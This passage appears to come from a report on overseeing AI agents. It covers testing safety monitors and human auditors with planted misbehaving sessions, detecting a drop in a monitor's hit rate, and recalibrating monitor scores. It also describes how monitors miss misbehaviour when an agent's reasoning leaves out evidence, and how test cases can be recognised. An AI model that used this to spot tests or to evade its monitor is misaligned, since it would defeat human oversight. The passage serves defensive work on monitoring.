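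**Testing the monitor** requires even less human effort, because a program can check whether the monitor flagged each planted session. Suppose a team plants 20 bad sessions. A monitor with a 90% hit rate will catch about 18 of them, and one that has fallen to 50% will catch about 10. If the team investigates whenever the monitor catches 14 or fewer, it will detect the fall 98% of the time and raise a false alarm about 1% of the time.

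If 1% of sessions are bad, reviewers would have to read about 2,000 randomly chosen sessions to find 20 real bad ones. At twenty minutes each, that would take one person about 17 working weeks. Small declines still take many seeded cases to detect. The same rule would detect a fall from 90% to 80% only a fifth of the time, and a team would need roughly 110 cases to detect it four-fifths of the time with the same risk of a false alarm.

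Seeded cases can also show whether a fall in correct alerts, say from 90 to 50, means that the agents are behaving better or that the monitor is missing more. Dividing the number of correct alerts by the hit rate gives an estimate of the number of bad sessions. If the monitor still catches 18 of 20 seeded cases, the estimate is 50/0.9, or about 56. If it catches only 10, the estimate is 50/0.5, or 100. With only 20 seeded cases, anything from about 70 to 185 would be plausible in the second case, but that is enough to show that the drop in alerts is not evidence of better behavior.

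A team can **test overseers** by planting cases in what they read. It could pair a session in which an agent did something harmful with a summary that omits the harm, and see whether the overseer notices. It could also plant harmful sessions among the unflagged ones that auditors read, and measure how many they catch. An auditor who catches 10 of 20 planted sessions is probably missing about half of the real ones, so the team would need to double its estimate of what the monitor missed.

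Such tests should include good signals as well as bad ones, because, as Liu argues, refusing all advice can look like resilience.

Seeded cases may be unlike real ones, as Anthropic warned about Apollo's synthetic attacks. Overseers can partly address this problem by looking at changes in the result instead of its level. Even if the seeded cases are easier than real ones, a fall from 18 to 10 on the same set means that something about the monitor has changed.

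This answer fails when the agent changes rather than the monitor. Suppose a team built its 20 cases from transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its agents now run on Astra, whose shorter reasoning often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. The monitor would still catch 18 of the 20 old cases but would miss more of the new agent's misbehaviour. The team has to make new cases with each new agent, for example by instructing it to misbehave in a closed test environment. An agent that follows such an instruction may reason about its misbehaviour more openly than one that misbehaves unprompted, so the new cases could still be too easy for the monitor.

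Overseers or monitors may also recognise the tests. A screener might spot the slightly wrong edges of an inserted gun, and an overseer might notice that the planted sessions all involve the same invented company. People could then do well on the tests while missing real problems. Test cases are harder to recognise when they differ as little as possible from real sessions. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, only the text of one command differed from the real session. A team can also ask people who have not seen the cases to pick out the planted ones, and replace the cases if those people do better than chance. Cases that have been used for a long time need replacing anyway, since a developer might have trained the monitor on them.

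Seeding also makes bad sessions look more common than they are. At a base rate of 0.1%, the monitor in the running example produces nine correct alerts and 200 false ones for every 10,000 sessions, a precision of 4%. If 20 seeded sessions add 18 correct alerts, the overseer will see a precision of 12%. A team can prevent this by telling the overseer which sessions were seeded as soon as each has been judged, and by leaving those sessions out of the published figures.

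The higher apparent base rate could help auditors. In the running example, only about one in 1,000 unflagged sessions is bad, and people are likely to miss something so rare. Adding 20 planted sessions to an audit of 600 would raise the share of bad sessions to about 3%. The auditors would have something to find, and feedback on the planted cases would remind them what misbehaviour looks like.

### Correcting the score before anyone sees it

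Notices, live displays and seeded cases with feedback all help an overseer learn that a signal has changed. An organisation could instead reduce how much the overseer has to learn by recalibrating the monitor's score automatically. A program groups past sessions by score, calculates what share of each group turned out to be bad, and shows the overseer that share in place of the score.

In the earlier example, 20 of the last 50 sessions that scored 8 were bad, so the overseer would see "40%" beside the next one. If a new agent model then produces more harmless sessions that look suspicious, and only 10 of the next 50 sessions that score 8 are bad, the display changes to "20%". An overseer who opens everything above 30% can keep the same rule even though the meaning of an 8 has changed, because 20% still means that one such session in five is bad.

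Srinivasan and Thomason made one version of their simulated AI overconfident. When it reported 95% confidence, it was right on average about 80% of the time, so a recalibrated display would have shown 80%. Their supporting explanations helped most with this version, and some of that help might have been unnecessary if the confidence figures had been right.

When only the base rate has changed, a program can correct every score at once, without waiting for new verdicts on each:

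new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If a score meant a 40% chance of harm when 1% of sessions were bad, the same score means about a 6% chance when 0.1% are bad. The experiments on system neglect found that people adjust poorly for such background conditions even when they know them, whereas a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. But the program's adjustment would be wrong if the hit rate had fallen while the base rate stayed the same. Seeded cases can help show which of the two rates has changed.

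Recalibration still depends on recent verdicts. If 20 overseers collect 200 verdicts a week, as in the earlier example, a program has about 50 for each of four score bands, enough for a rough weekly correction. A team must also still choose how far back to look, but it can make that choice once and test it on past data, instead of leaving it to each overseer's memory.

Recalibration also cannot recover information that the monitor has lost. If a new agent's bad sessions get the same scores as its harmless ones, a perfectly recalibrated display will show the base rate for every session. Those figures would be accurate but would not help anyone decide which sessions to read. If the verdicts come only from alerts, the program has no data for correcting low scores, so a random audit would still have to supply verdicts on unflagged sessions.

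The first correction could mislead experienced overseers. Someone who has learned that a displayed 80% means about 40% may halve the corrected figure of 40% and treat it as 20%. Bansal and colleagues identified this problem, in which an improvement to the display conflicts with what its user has learned. Overseers therefore need a notice when recalibration begins. The display should also mark large later corrections, since a sudden fall in every figure may mean that the monitor needs repair.

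Summaries can't be corrected in the same way. A program can replace an 8 with "40%", but it can't add a harmful action that the summary left out unless it finds the action in the transcript. Overseers will still have to learn what summaries tend to omit. Planted sessions are well suited to teaching this, because the team can show the overseer the missing step right after the overseer decides.
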